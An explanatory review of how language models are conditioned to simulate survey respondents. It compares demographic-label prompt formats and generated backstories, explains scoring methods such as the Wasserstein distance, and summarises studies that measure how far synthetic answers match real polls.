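# Conditioning Synthetic Survey Respondents: Demographic Labels, Backstories and Prompt Sensitivity

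## How a language model is made to answer a survey as someone else

A synthetic respondent is a language model prompted to answer survey questions as a particular person or kind of person. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. A researcher writes a description of somebody (the persona), adds a survey question after it, and records the model's output as that person's answer. Putting such text before the question is usually called conditioning. Repeating this for a few thousand personas produces a table that looks much like the results of an opinion poll.

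Political scientists, market researchers and AI developers all use the technique but disagree about how far to trust it. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, is among the sceptics. Smith reported in *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (2026) that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

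### Why ask a model instead of a person

Researchers propose replacing human participants with language models mostly because people are slow and expensive to survey. In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (2024), Agnew, Bergman and colleagues reviewed sixteen such proposals. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale, eight mentioned cost, eight wanted more diverse data, and six wanted to protect participants from harm. According to one proposal, the model costs about a thirtieth as much as workers on MTurk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Commercial vendors now promise survey answers within minutes, as Suchecki and Florès note in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

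Some people are also hard to reach whatever the survey's budget. *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2024) lists homeless, ill, disabled and incarcerated people. Nobody can consult some other people at all, which matters to AI developers who want a system to respect the values of everyone it affects.

Studies differ in how much they depend on the synthetic answers. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, used personas of absent stakeholders, such as local shop owners, to raise overlooked points in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. A bad answer there wastes some discussion time, although one delegate feared the personas would be "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices". Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, used personas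 in place of the public while developing a system in which AI agents negotiate AI safety policy on people's behalf. They did not intend the personas to forecast human behaviour accurately, and they later ran the system with 746 real participants.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) describes a use with no such second step. It simulated a citizens' assembly from US Census profiles, then trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to share the assembly's preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Because no human assembly voted, the model was trained to match the simulation, including any errors in it.

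Some objections to simulated participants would remain even if models improved. Agnew and colleagues argue that taking part in research gives people some power over it, such as the power to withhold data or complain, and that simulating participants transfers this power to the developer. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that groups of language models lack the variety of perspectives that makes deliberation among citizens worth having, so a simulated assembly is a different kind of thing from a real one.

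### One question from start to finish

In July 2021, Pew asked 10,221 members of its American Trends Panel, a standing panel of randomly selected US adults, whether various changes were good or bad for society. One was "A decline in the share of Americans belonging to an organized religion". Respondents could choose very good, somewhat good, neither good nor bad, somewhat bad or very bad. Moon and colleagues asked language models the same question.

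The prompt begins with the persona, which in the simplest version is a few first-person sentences giving age, income, education, race and gender ("My age is 65+"). Moon and colleagues' method instead uses a life story that a model wrote beforehand. The prompt then includes a reminder to keep earlier answers in mind, since the questions are asked in sequence and the prompt retains every previous question and answer. After that, it gives the current question, five options lettered A to E, and an instruction to answer with one letter, and it ends with the word "Answer:".

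Pew reverses the order of such options at random, so some people see "very good" first and others see "very bad" first. Moon and colleagues did the same, so the letter A means opposite things for different personas, and the researcher has to match each letter to the option it stood for before counting the answers.

The model now continues the text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. After "Answer:", much of the probability should fall on the five options. Normally the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

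A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 1 the program uses the probabilities unchanged. At a temperature T it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one, so temperatures below 1 favour the likelier options. At temperature 0.7, for example, probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent become roughly 57, 28 and 15 per cent. As the temperature approaches zero, the first option's probability approaches 100 per cent.

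There are two main ways to read the answer. One is to read the token probabilities directly, without sampling a reply. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) takes the probabilities of the option letters, ignores all other continuations and rescales the letter probabilities to add up to one. It handles the option of refusing to answer separately. With this method, a single pass through the model gives a distribution of answers for one persona. The other way is to let the model write a reply and then find the chosen option in the text. Moon and colleagues did this to estimate a persona's likely age or income, drawing forty replies at temperature 1 and counting the answers. The first method would have missed a reply like "I am 25 years old" because it contains no option letter.

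The option a model ranks as most probable can differ from the one it gives in its written answer, and how often this happens depends on the kind of model. A base model has learned only to continue text. Given a first-person description, it continues in the voice of whoever might have written it, but it follows instructions badly and its free text can be impossible to interpret. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives this as the reason researchers ranked the options by probability when using early base models. An instruction-tuned model, such as those behind chat products, has been trained further to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant. It may open with "Sure" or decline to discuss religion, and then the probabilities at the first token reveal little about the answer that follows.

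*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared models' most probable answer letter with their written answer on 414 Pew questions about public issues. The two differed 66% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13% for the largest. Those models are old now, but the choice of method still matters. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of extracting an answer over 32 million simulated responses and found that they differed significantly in how well the results matched human data.

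Finally, the researcher averages the personas' responses, with each persona contributing one answer or one set of probabilities. The result is the synthetic response distribution, the share choosing each option. The researcher builds the human distribution the same way, usually giving more weight to people from groups the survey under-sampled.

### The GPT-3 experiments

The technique in its present form dates to *Out of One, Many* (2022), by Argyle, Busby and colleagues. *Out of One, Many* used GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI had released in 2020. It argued that GPT-3 contained many biases, belonging to many kinds of author, and that a suitable description could select among them. Critics at the time tended to treat the model's bias as a single overall slant. The paper also coined the term "algorithmic fidelity" for how closely the links between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances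 in a model match those in human groups.

Argyle and colleagues proposed four tests of algorithmic fidelity. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, but able to infer the persona from the answers. The answers should follow naturally from the persona in form and content. The relationships between demographics, ideas and behaviour should match those in human data. Argyle and colleagues set no numerical pass mark for any test.

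They also had to deal with the fact that people who write on the internet are not a representative sample. If B stands for a persona and V for a vote, the model's unprompted output mixes the votes of all personas in the proportions of its training text:

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all personas B.

Their remedy, silicon sampling, takes the personas from a representative survey, which replaces P(B) with the proportions in the real population. It doesn't correct P(V | B), the way a given kind of person votes, so the model must already have that right.

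The best-known test took its personas from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. For each respondent, the researchers wrote up to ten facts in the first person, including race, age, party, ideology and church attendance, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". They summed the probabilities of equivalent tokens ("Donald", "TRUMP" and so on). The average probability of a vote for Trump in 2016 was 0.432, compared with 0.477 among the human respondents. For Romney in 2012, the figures were 0.391 and 0.404. For Trump in 2020, an election held after GPT-3's training data ended, they were 0.472 and 0.412.

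The candidate GPT-3 rated more likely matched the individual respondent's reported vote in 85 to 89% of cases. The personas stated party and ideology, which already predict most votes, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. The match was 97% among strong partisans but between 53 and 62% among pure independents, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

In another experiment, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Republicans or Democrats. Human judges thought people had written 61.2% of its lists, and 61.7% of the lists that people had in fact written. The experiment cost $29 in GPT-3 fees. Argyle and colleagues concluded that once researchers had established fidelity for a topic, they could use such samples before collecting human data, or even without collecting any. They did not claim to simulate any specific individual. Researchers still use the approach, now with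 much stronger models, but *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from GPT-5.4 diverged meaningfully from human ones.

### Scoring the answers

"Matches human data" can mean at least four things. The weakest is agreement on averages. Number the five options on religion from 1 (very good) to 5 (very bad) and take these invented results, in per cent:

| | Very good | Somewhat good | Neither | Somewhat bad | Very bad |
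|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Model | 0 | 10 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| Humans, running total | 10 | 30 | 70 | 90 | 100 |
| Model, running total | 0 | 10 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Gap between totals | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 |

Both averages are exactly 3, so on this test the model is perfect. Yet it has lost everyone with a strong view.

Comparing the distributions reveals the problem. The common score is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution must move, and how far along the scale, to turn it into the other. Here 10 per cent of the humans would have to move from "very good" to "somewhat good" and 20 per cent from "somewhat good" to the middle, with the same shifts towards the middle from the other end. When the options have a fixed order, the distance is the sum of the gaps in the bottom row, which is 60 percentage points, or 0.6 of a scale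 step per respondent. The largest possible distance on a five-point scale is four steps, so dividing by four gives 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Santurkar and colleagues subtract this figure from 1 to get a score they call alignment, which here would be 0.85.

They preferred the Wasserstein distance to simpler measures because it accounts for how far apart answers are. Suppose every human answers "a great deal", while one model always answers "a fair amount" and another always answers "not at all". A measure that only checks whether answers match rates the two models as equally wrong, while the Wasserstein distance puts the first much closer to the humans.

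Even two groups of real people differ a little by chance. Moon and colleagues repeatedly split the respondents to a Pew survey on food and biomedical issues into random halves and found an average distance of 0.057 between the halves' answers. On the same measure, the answers of the base model Llama-3-70B, given short demographic descriptions, were 0.254 from the human answers. Those of its instruction-tuned version were farther away, at 0.462.

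A third kind of agreement concerns the correlations between questions. People who regret the decline of religion may also tend to oppose same-sex marriage, and a synthetic sample could match the distribution of answers to each question but miss the correlation between them. Moon and colleagues compute the correlation between every pair of questions, once for humans and once for the model. They square the differences between the two sets of correlations, add them up and take the square root.

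The most demanding test compares each synthetic respondent with the one real person it describes. Matching the distributions of human answers doesn't show that a model can match individuals, because shuffling the answers among respondents would leave every distribution unchanged. Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. The synthetic answers correlated at 0.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 0.55 (GPT-5-mini) with the estimated typical answer for the person's profile, but at 0.28 and 0.26 with the person's actual answers.

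### Reliability and validity

A person's own answer is an imperfect benchmark, since the same person might answer differently next week. Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, writes an observed score as X = T + E, where T is the true score and E is the error. Reliability is how far a measurement gives the same result when only irrelevant conditions change, meaning that E is small. Validity is how far it captures what it is meant to measure. A model that picks "neither good nor bad" for every persona in every layout is perfectly reliable but is not a valid measure of opinion on religion. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) treats algorithmic fidelity as a validity concept because inferences from the model to real people are invalid where fidelity is low.

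The order of the options and the layout of the prompt should not affect a synthetic respondent's answers, but they can. The errors they cause may not cancel out in a large sample. If every persona gets the options in the same order and the model tends to choose the first one, all the answers shift the same way, and adding more personas will not correct this. A researcher can detect such a shift using only the model, by changing the order and running the survey again. Checking whether the answers are valid requires real answers from the people being simulated, so it cannot be done for people who cannot be surveyed.

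## Demographic labels: describing a respondent by a list of attributes

The simplest persona is a list of facts that questionnaires routinely collect, such as age, sex, race, education, income and political party. A researcher can copy the list from a survey's records but still has to turn it into text, and there are several ways to do that.

### One person in three formats

Santurkar and colleagues used three formats, which they called QA, BIO and PORTRAY. In QA, the persona is a set of multiple-choice survey questions with the respondent's answers filled in, using Pew's own wording. In BIO, the respondent describes herself in free text. In PORTRAY, the researcher tells the model to pretend to be a member of the group. Their prompts named one group at a time, such as Democrats, but later studies usually combine several attributes. Here is an invented respondent, a 68-year-old Black woman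 who finished high school and considers herself a Democrat, in all three:

| Format | Text placed before the survey question |
|---|---|
| QA | What is your age? (Four age bands follow, lettered A to D, the last being 65 or over.) Answer: D. In politics today, do you consider yourself A. a Republican, B. a Democrat, C. an independent, D. something else? Answer: B. (The same again for sex, race and education.) |
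| BIO | I am 68 years old. I am a Black woman. I finished high school and did not go to college. In politics, I consider myself a Democrat. |
| PORTRAY | Pretend you are a 68-year-old Black woman who finished high school and considers herself a Democrat. |

The QA version loses a little information, since an age of 68 becomes "65 or over", but it suits a base model because it looks like a half-completed questionnaire that the next survey question continues. PORTRAY is an instruction and works best with an instruction-tuned model. Some researchers list attributes without writing sentences. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes each American voter by six fields separated by semicolons, beginning "Race/ethnicity: White; Gender: woman; Age: 40".

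Santurkar and colleagues tried their formats on nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, using 1,498 Pew questions. Without any persona, the models' answers were about as far from the US public's as Democrats' are from Republicans' on climate change. Most models moved closer to a group when prompted to answer as its members, but only modestly. The groups the models had represented badly without a persona, such as people over 65 and widowed people, remained badly represented.

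### How the format moves the answers

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected the prompts of 47 earlier papers and found that they differed in how they assign the model a role and how they signal the demographics. To assign the role, researchers can address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think about such a person, or set up an interview in which the persona has already answered some questions. To signal the demographics, they can state them in ordinary words, state them with their category ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only imply them through a title and surname such as "Ms. Hernandez".

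Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations of the three role formats and three kinds of signal, in two phrasings each, on five instruction-tuned models. The models answered 100 Pew questions and also wrote self-descriptions and social media biographies. The interview format and the names worked best, producing fewer stereotypes, closer agreement with human survey answers and smaller disparities between groups. But two of the five models did worse than random answering on the Pew questions. Larger models did not do better either. OLMo-2-7B, one of the smallest models, simulated the groups better than Llama-3.3-70B, which has ten times as many parameters.

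Stereotyping was measured by counting the words that appeared significantly more often for a group than for White or male personas. A high count was treated as a warning sign because there is little evidence that race and gender alone shape how people describe themselves. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the most such words. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. Good results in free text don't imply good results on a survey, though. On the Pew questions, the models matched Black respondents best and White respondents worst.

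A surname may work better than a stated category because stating an identity can elicit the way outsiders portray a group instead of the way its members answer. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) reported this effect in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. The training text may explain it. A sentence containing the words "Hispanic woman" is often about Hispanic women, whereas a Hispanic woman complaining online about her taxes seldom mentions that she is one. A model prompted with the label would then draw mostly on the first kind of text. This is a serious fault in a survey of values, because outsiders' views of a group can be mistaken for the group's own opinion.

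Lutz and colleagues cite Beck, Schuff and colleagues' *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness* (2024) as showing that results can vary significantly with how the prompt states the demographics. Later work hasn't settled which format works best. Giorgi and colleagues (2024) found that stated attributes worked better than implied ones in tasks where models annotated or generated text, the opposite of what Lutz and colleagues found with names. Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, asked one model to answer as the person and then to predict the person's answer, and found no detectable difference, although neither version predicted individuals usefully. Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, warn against drawing conclusions from a single cue, particularly a very explicit one that real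 users would rarely give. A researcher studying Hispanic women, for example, should therefore signal the group in more than one way and check that the finding holds each time.

### Which attributes, and how many

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) report in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* that most studies use country, gender, age and education, and some add income, ideology, marital status or employment. They point out that each added attribute makes the persona more specific but leaves fewer real people to check it against. A survey of 2,000 Americans might include a few dozen older Black women, and almost none who also vote Republican.

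Another problem with that last combination is that models are harder to steer towards profiles whose traits rarely occur together, a finding by Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) that *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) cites in its summary of the field. If the invented respondent above were a Republican, the model might well give her the answers of a typical Republican or a typical older Black woman. A survey meant to represent minorities within minorities depends on simulating such people accurately.

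On political questions, political labels matter most. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) found that adding party and ideology reduced prediction error, while demographic attributes added little once the prompt included them. Giorgi and colleagues found that ideology affected the models' output most and gender least. This makes sense, since party often predicts a person's opinion on gun control better than age does. If a persona omits politics, the model has to infer them from race, age and education.

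Adding attributes of every kind is riskier. Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, could lower performance by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with correct answers. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that, in one annotation task, giving all the demographic attributes together substantially reduced every model's agreement with human annotators. An attribute can also be informative about people without the model being able to use it. Elsewhere in the same study, a conventional statistical classifier predicted the human labels best from age, yet adding age to the prompt cut one model's agreement score from 0.248 to 0.152.

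Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, looked for the cause inside the models. They gave each persona the same questions, averaged the model's internal activations over its replies, and measured how far apart the personas were. In a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, personas became more alike, rather than more distinct, as their descriptions grew. The average distance fell from 14.38 for personas with only age and gender to 5.90 for the most detailed ones. This distance doesn't measure accuracy, but in a test on marketing predictions, added detail came with lower accuracy too. Predictions were correct 61.8% of the time for personas with only age and gender, compared with 52.7% for detailed customer profiles written by a program and 50.7% for those written by experts.

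Other studies did find gains from longer descriptions. Xie and colleagues (2026) reported that more attributes made synthetic survey answers more realistic. Hwang and colleagues (2023) found that three past opinions closely related to the question did as well as demographics, ideology and sixteen randomly chosen opinions combined. This may explain the conflicting results, since the attributes' relevance to the question seems to matter more than their number.

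Researchers also choose the order of the attributes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* keeps its six fields in the same order for every voter, which makes the personas comparable. But if the model gives extra weight to the last field, it does so for every persona, so researchers have to shuffle the fields to detect the effect because comparing personas won't reveal it.

### What labels can explain at best

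Even a perfect model could infer only a limited amount about a person from a list of labels. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, used regression to measure how well people's demographic and similar attributes predicted their answers in subjective language tasks, mostly judgements about texts. The attributes explained less than 10% of the variance in most tasks.

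What this implies depends on whether one cares about individuals or groups. If Y is an answer and X is the set of labels, the variance of the answers splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first part comes from differences between the average answers of people with different labels. The second is the average spread among people with the same labels. Hu and Collier's figure is an estimate of the first part's share of the total. If that share is 10%, the best possible guess from the labels correlates with people's answers at about 0.32 (√0.10). Two people with identical labels will often disagree, but a prompt built only from those labels would be the same for both.

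Groups can differ widely in their average answers even when demographic attributes can predict individual answers only weakly, and a model could in principle reproduce those group differences exactly. Suppose 65% of one group and 35% of another group of equal size answer yes to a yes/no question. Most pollsters would call that a deep divide, yet group membership explains only 9% of the variance in answers (for two equal groups centred on 50%, the share is the square of the gap, here 0.3²).

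The 10% figure does not limit how closely demographic prompting can match the distribution of human answers, although Czolgowski and Iyasele treat it as a realistic ceiling. If 65% of one group and 35% of another say "yes", a model that drew answers at those rates would match both distributions perfectly despite having almost no information about any individual. The figure does imply that most of the variety in a good synthetic sample must come from something other than the labels. If every persona in the first group says "yes" because most of its members do, the sample's distribution is wrong even though each answer is the best guess for that persona.

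The ceiling also varies with the subject. It is far higher for votes, which party largely predicts, than for broader social attitudes, where it can be below 10%. Wang regressed answers to the European Social Survey, which covers 30 countries and topics from trust to immigration, on five demographic variables. Within countries, the typical correlation between prediction and answer was 0.210, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. For synthetic respondents with up to 20 attributes, the correlation was at most 0.028. So the models Wang tested were far below the ceiling and used little of the limited information in the labels.

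### Tests against real surveys

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, February 2026) directly tested whether labels help at all. Its personas described US participants in the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of what people believe and care about, using up to eight attributes, including religion, occupation and ethnicity. Two open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered 31 of the survey's questions, once with a persona and once with the same prompt minus the persona. This gave more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs.

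The share of answers that exactly matched the real person's hardly moved:

| | No persona | Persona |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 37.0% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39.1% | 39.8% |
| Random guessing | 27.3% | |

A score that gave partial credit for near misses produced a similar result overall, but the effect differed between groups. With Llama, the persona raised the match for low-income respondents from 34.7% to 36.6% but lowered it for people in their fifties from 37.4% to 36.0%. The largest changes were in very small groups. Among 13 people who had never had a job, the match fell from 39.2% to 30.6%. Much of that drop could be chance with so few people, but researchers also have the least human data on very small groups and are most tempted to use synthetic data for them.

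Both models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023. Scoring by exact match also rewards a model for ignoring minority opinion. If 60% of a group choose one answer and 40% another, a model that always gives the majority answer matches individuals 60% of the time, while a model that reproduces the group's real proportions matches only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). A persona that makes the overall distribution more realistic might therefore not raise the score.

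Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026), in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, scored whole distributions of answers and got a more favourable result. They used four surveys from the United States and Germany and six models, and built each persona from five attributes chosen for the question. On average, personas beat the no-persona baseline under every method of choosing attributes. Personas worked best on questions that divided the public. Where nearly everyone agrees, the model's default answer is usually the majority's, and a persona can only move it away from that answer. These personas could include attitudes and behaviour as well as demographics, which probably explains some of the difference from the World Values Survey test.

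In their comparison of selection methods, attributes that correlated with the answers in existing survey data made better personas than attributes the language model had picked as important. The model's picks were also unstable. On average, the largest Llama chose the same top attribute in only 58% of repeated runs. But selecting attributes by correlation requires human answers to the same question or a similar one, and researchers don't have those when they study a population nobody can survey.

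Country is the label with the clearest benefit. For each of 42 questions in the European Social Survey, Wang compared the 30 countries' real average answers with the synthetic ones. When the personas gave only age and gender, the median correlation was -0.03, meaning that the model had no idea which countries would score high. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52. The name alone, with no other facts, did equally well. On questions whose scale ran in the expected direction, swapping in the wrong country made the results worse than leaving the country out, so the model was clearly using the name. (On many questions with a reversed scale, the model ranked countries backwards, largely because of how the prompt presented the scale.)

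Adding more detail about each person did not raise the correlation, which was 0.44 with the full set of 20 attributes. Adding political or socioeconomic information to the short persona lowered it. Wang concludes that the country's name triggers a general assumption about the country, which the model does not revise when given facts about the respondent. The assumption puts the countries in roughly the right order but understates the differences between them. With the country label alone, the synthetic averages varied about a fifth as much between countries as the real ones. Estimating each country's result by averaging its neighbours' real results, without a language model, ranked the countries about as well and came more than three times closer to the true values.

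Wang used models with seven and eight billion parameters, but newer commercial models show a similar benefit, and possibly a larger one. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), country was one item in a longer profile. On one outcome, synthetic averages for the 27 EU countries correlated with real averages at 0.727 for Gemini and 0.702 for Claude. These correlations are high enough to suggest which countries might be worth surveying, but we can learn little from them about disagreement within a country. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) proposes describing people by their measured positions on broad cultural values, which differ between neighbours as well as between nations, but this again requires surveying those people first.

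### From one label to a full profile

Researchers often test one attribute at a time and then add it to a longer description, assuming its effect will be much the same. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested this assumption in open models with seven to nine billion parameters. For each of 57 attributes, from demographics to daily habits, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in that attribute (high or low tolerance for risk, for example) and asked a question with two possible answers, A and B. They measured the attribute's effect as the change in the log odds, log(P(A)/P(B)), between the two prompts.

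They then inserted single traits into full profiles and measured the effects again. In base models, the traits kept only 2 to 10% of their original strength. Suppose a trait on its own moves the probability of answering A from 50% to 73%. Inside a full profile, the same trait would move it from 50% to between 50.5% and 52.5%.

Some weakening is reasonable, because knowing that someone is cautious tells you less once you know they have held the same insured, salaried job for thirty years. But a reduction this large means a researcher can't test "Democrat" by itself and assume the model will give it similar weight in a page of biography. Zhou and colleagues couldn't tell whether the other facts weakened the trait's effect through their meaning or just by making the prompt longer.

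Effects didn't transfer reliably between prompts or models either. The researchers estimated how training a base model into an assistant strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect, then reworded the prompt. In all six model pairs, estimates from the new wording predicted answers better than the old estimates with a single overall adjustment. Changing only the worked examples in the prompt mattered less, and the old estimates often remained useful. Estimates from another model barely improved predictions.

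Zhou and colleagues also compared the models with human survey data to see whether these effects were true to life. When two groups differed, the models got the direction of the difference right 57 to 70% of the time, for instance whether women were more likely than men to say yes. Chance would give 50%, and two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time. Labels could in theory get group averages right, but these models often got the direction of the difference between groups wrong.

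In six of eight comparisons between versions of a model, the version whose answers changed more in response to the persona was further from the human data, because its answers shifted too far. Adjusting the temperature to fit human answers removed most of this extra error, but it can't correct a difference that goes in the wrong direction.

### Choosing attributes from published research

If relevance matters more than quantity, researchers must choose what is relevant to each question. In *MetaPersona*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) base this choice on studies from social science journals. They had GPT-5.2 read the titles and abstracts of 11,638 studies of human subjects and record what each measured and how the variables were related. For example, one study of political misinformation reports that anger and anxiety change how strongly partisanship affects belief in false claims.

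Given a new survey topic, the program retrieves the 100 most similar studies, and a language model narrows them to 20. The program combines their findings into a diagram that links demographics to psychological attributes, and those attributes to the answer of interest. It keeps the three attributes with the most documented links to both demographics and the answer. It then randomly draws each persona's values for these attributes, with probabilities based on the persona's demographics and the relationships in the literature. For a test of who believes fake headlines, a persona might be given a score for cognitive reflection, the habit of checking one's first intuition. Abstracts rarely report how an attribute is distributed or how strong a relationship is, so GPT-5.2 often had to guess.

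Ye and colleagues matched each persona to a real respondent and tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. On software developers' attitudes to AI tools, GPT-5.2's agreement with the real respondents rose from 0.059 with labels alone to 0.320 with MetaPersona (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Results on income redistribution were mixed, and GPT-5.2's average error was slightly smaller with labels alone than with MetaPersona.

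On fake headlines, MetaPersona reduced the typical error in all three models. For GPT-5.2, it fell from 0.310 to 0.270 on a scale from 0 to 1. The square of this error is the sum of the squared bias (how far the average is too high or too low) and the squared scatter around that bias. GPT-5.2 had greatly overestimated how well people spot fake news, and MetaPersona cut this bias from 0.248 to 0.118, but the scatter rose from 0.186 to 0.243. In all three models, the improvement came entirely from a more accurate average, while the scatter in the errors about individuals grew.

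This is to be expected, because the program draws the psychological scores from the respondent's demographics, and they therefore contain no new facts about that person. The scores can give the model information about how people with such labels tend to think, and they add random variation that a real population also has. Generated backstories, the more popular way to supplement sparse labels, start from the same short list of facts.

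## Backstories: generating a life story for the model to continue

Anthology, the method Moon and colleagues proposed, also uses no facts about a respondent beyond the labels, but it generates the life stories before using those labels. A base model writes thousands of stories about invented people, and the researcher then finds the one that best fits each survey respondent. Because each story describes an individual instead of elaborating on a group, the synthetic sample might have some of the variety that labels leave out.

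### From a life story to a survey answer

The base model continues a text that begins with the question "Tell me about yourself". Moon and colleagues kept the question plain because complicated or academic wording tended to produce highly educated narrators. They sampled at temperature 1 and published about 10,000 stories. In one, a narrator in their sixties recalls a childhood in the backwoods, with Kool-Aid and powdered milk for breakfast and a mother who couldn't resist roses at 29 cents a stem when the child wanted bread. The story gives the narrator's age and poverty directly. Its tone is also fond and a little resentful, and the hope is that such details influence the model's later answers in ways that a list of labels cannot. Real memoirs and oral histories would have the same advantage, but Moon and colleagues found too few public ones to represent a national sample.

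The researcher does not choose the narrator's demographics and so has to estimate them. After each story, the model answers the survey's demographic questions many times. If 32 of 40 replies put the narrator at 65 or over, the estimated probability of that age group is 0.8. This estimate cannot be checked against a true value because the narrator is fictional.

Each real respondent then needs a story. The score for respondent i and story j is the product of the probabilities that the narrator has each of the respondent's k traits:

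w(i, j) = P(d_j1 = t_i1) × P(d_j2 = t_i2) × … × P(d_jk = t_ik)

Here t_i1 is the respondent's first trait and d_j1 is the narrator's uncertain value for it. Ruth and Helen are invented respondents, both over 65. Only Helen has a degree.

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being 65 or over | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability of having no degree | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Score for Ruth | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
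| Score for Helen | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 |

Greedy matching gives each respondent their highest-scoring story, so Ruth and Helen both get A. One-to-one matching uses each story only once and picks the assignment with the highest total score. Giving Ruth A and Helen B totals 0.51, while the reverse totals 0.59, so Ruth gets B, even though A suits her better. Greedy matching produces closer fits, but a sample of several thousand respondents may then contain far fewer distinct narrators.

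Scores fall quickly as the number of traits grows. A story with a 0.8 chance of fitting each of six traits scores only 0.26, so even a good match will often be wrong about at least one trait. After matching, Moon and colleagues append the real respondent's labels to the story. If the story implies a narrator of 70 and the respondent is 58, the prompt contains both ages. Anthology therefore adds stories to labels rather than replacing them, and comparing it with labels alone measures what the story adds.

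The survey then runs in series, so that each answer can be consistent with the previous ones as well as with the story.

Moon and colleagues consider instruction-tuned models completely unsuitable for writing or continuing life stories. Asked for a life story, such models gave short, evasive and vague replies. Given a story and asked what the narrator would do, they chose only positive and helpful actions, even where a real person might not. The models' answers also leaned towards the opinions of particular groups, especially liberals. Moon and colleagues see all this as the intended result of training a model to have one helpful, unemotional voice, whereas a base model can still continue a text in any of the voices it learned from.

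### How much the stories add

Moon and colleagues tested the method on three Pew surveys, using six to eight questions from each. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance from the human answers. The biography and question-and-answer rows show results for the BIO and QA label formats.

| | Wave 34: food and biomedicine | Wave 92: politics | Wave 99: AI and human enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
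| **Llama-3-70B** | | | |
| Biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Question and answer | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
| Story written from the labels | 0.244 | 0.419 | 0.302 |
| Matched story, one-to-one | 0.229 | 0.337 | 0.327 |
| Matched story, greedy | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| **Mixtral-8x22B** | | | |
| Biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Question and answer | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Story written from the labels | 0.236 | 0.378 | 0.215 |
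| Matched story, one-to-one | 0.257 | 0.408 | 0.353 |
| Matched story, greedy | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| **Two halves of the human sample** | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, greedily matched stories did best on all three surveys, but not by much. On Wave 34 they reduced the distance from 0.238 to 0.227, closing about 6% of the gap between the better label format and the human figure. With so few questions, a difference that small could depend on which ones the researchers chose.

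Mixtral's results are less favourable. On Wave 92, a plain biography beat every version of the backstory, which contradicts the paper's statement that Anthology consistently outperforms the other methods. On Wave 99, the biography also beat the matched stories by a wide margin, but stories written from the respondent's labels beat both. Those label-based stories were Llama's worst option on Wave 92. Someone studying a population with no human data could not know which version to use.

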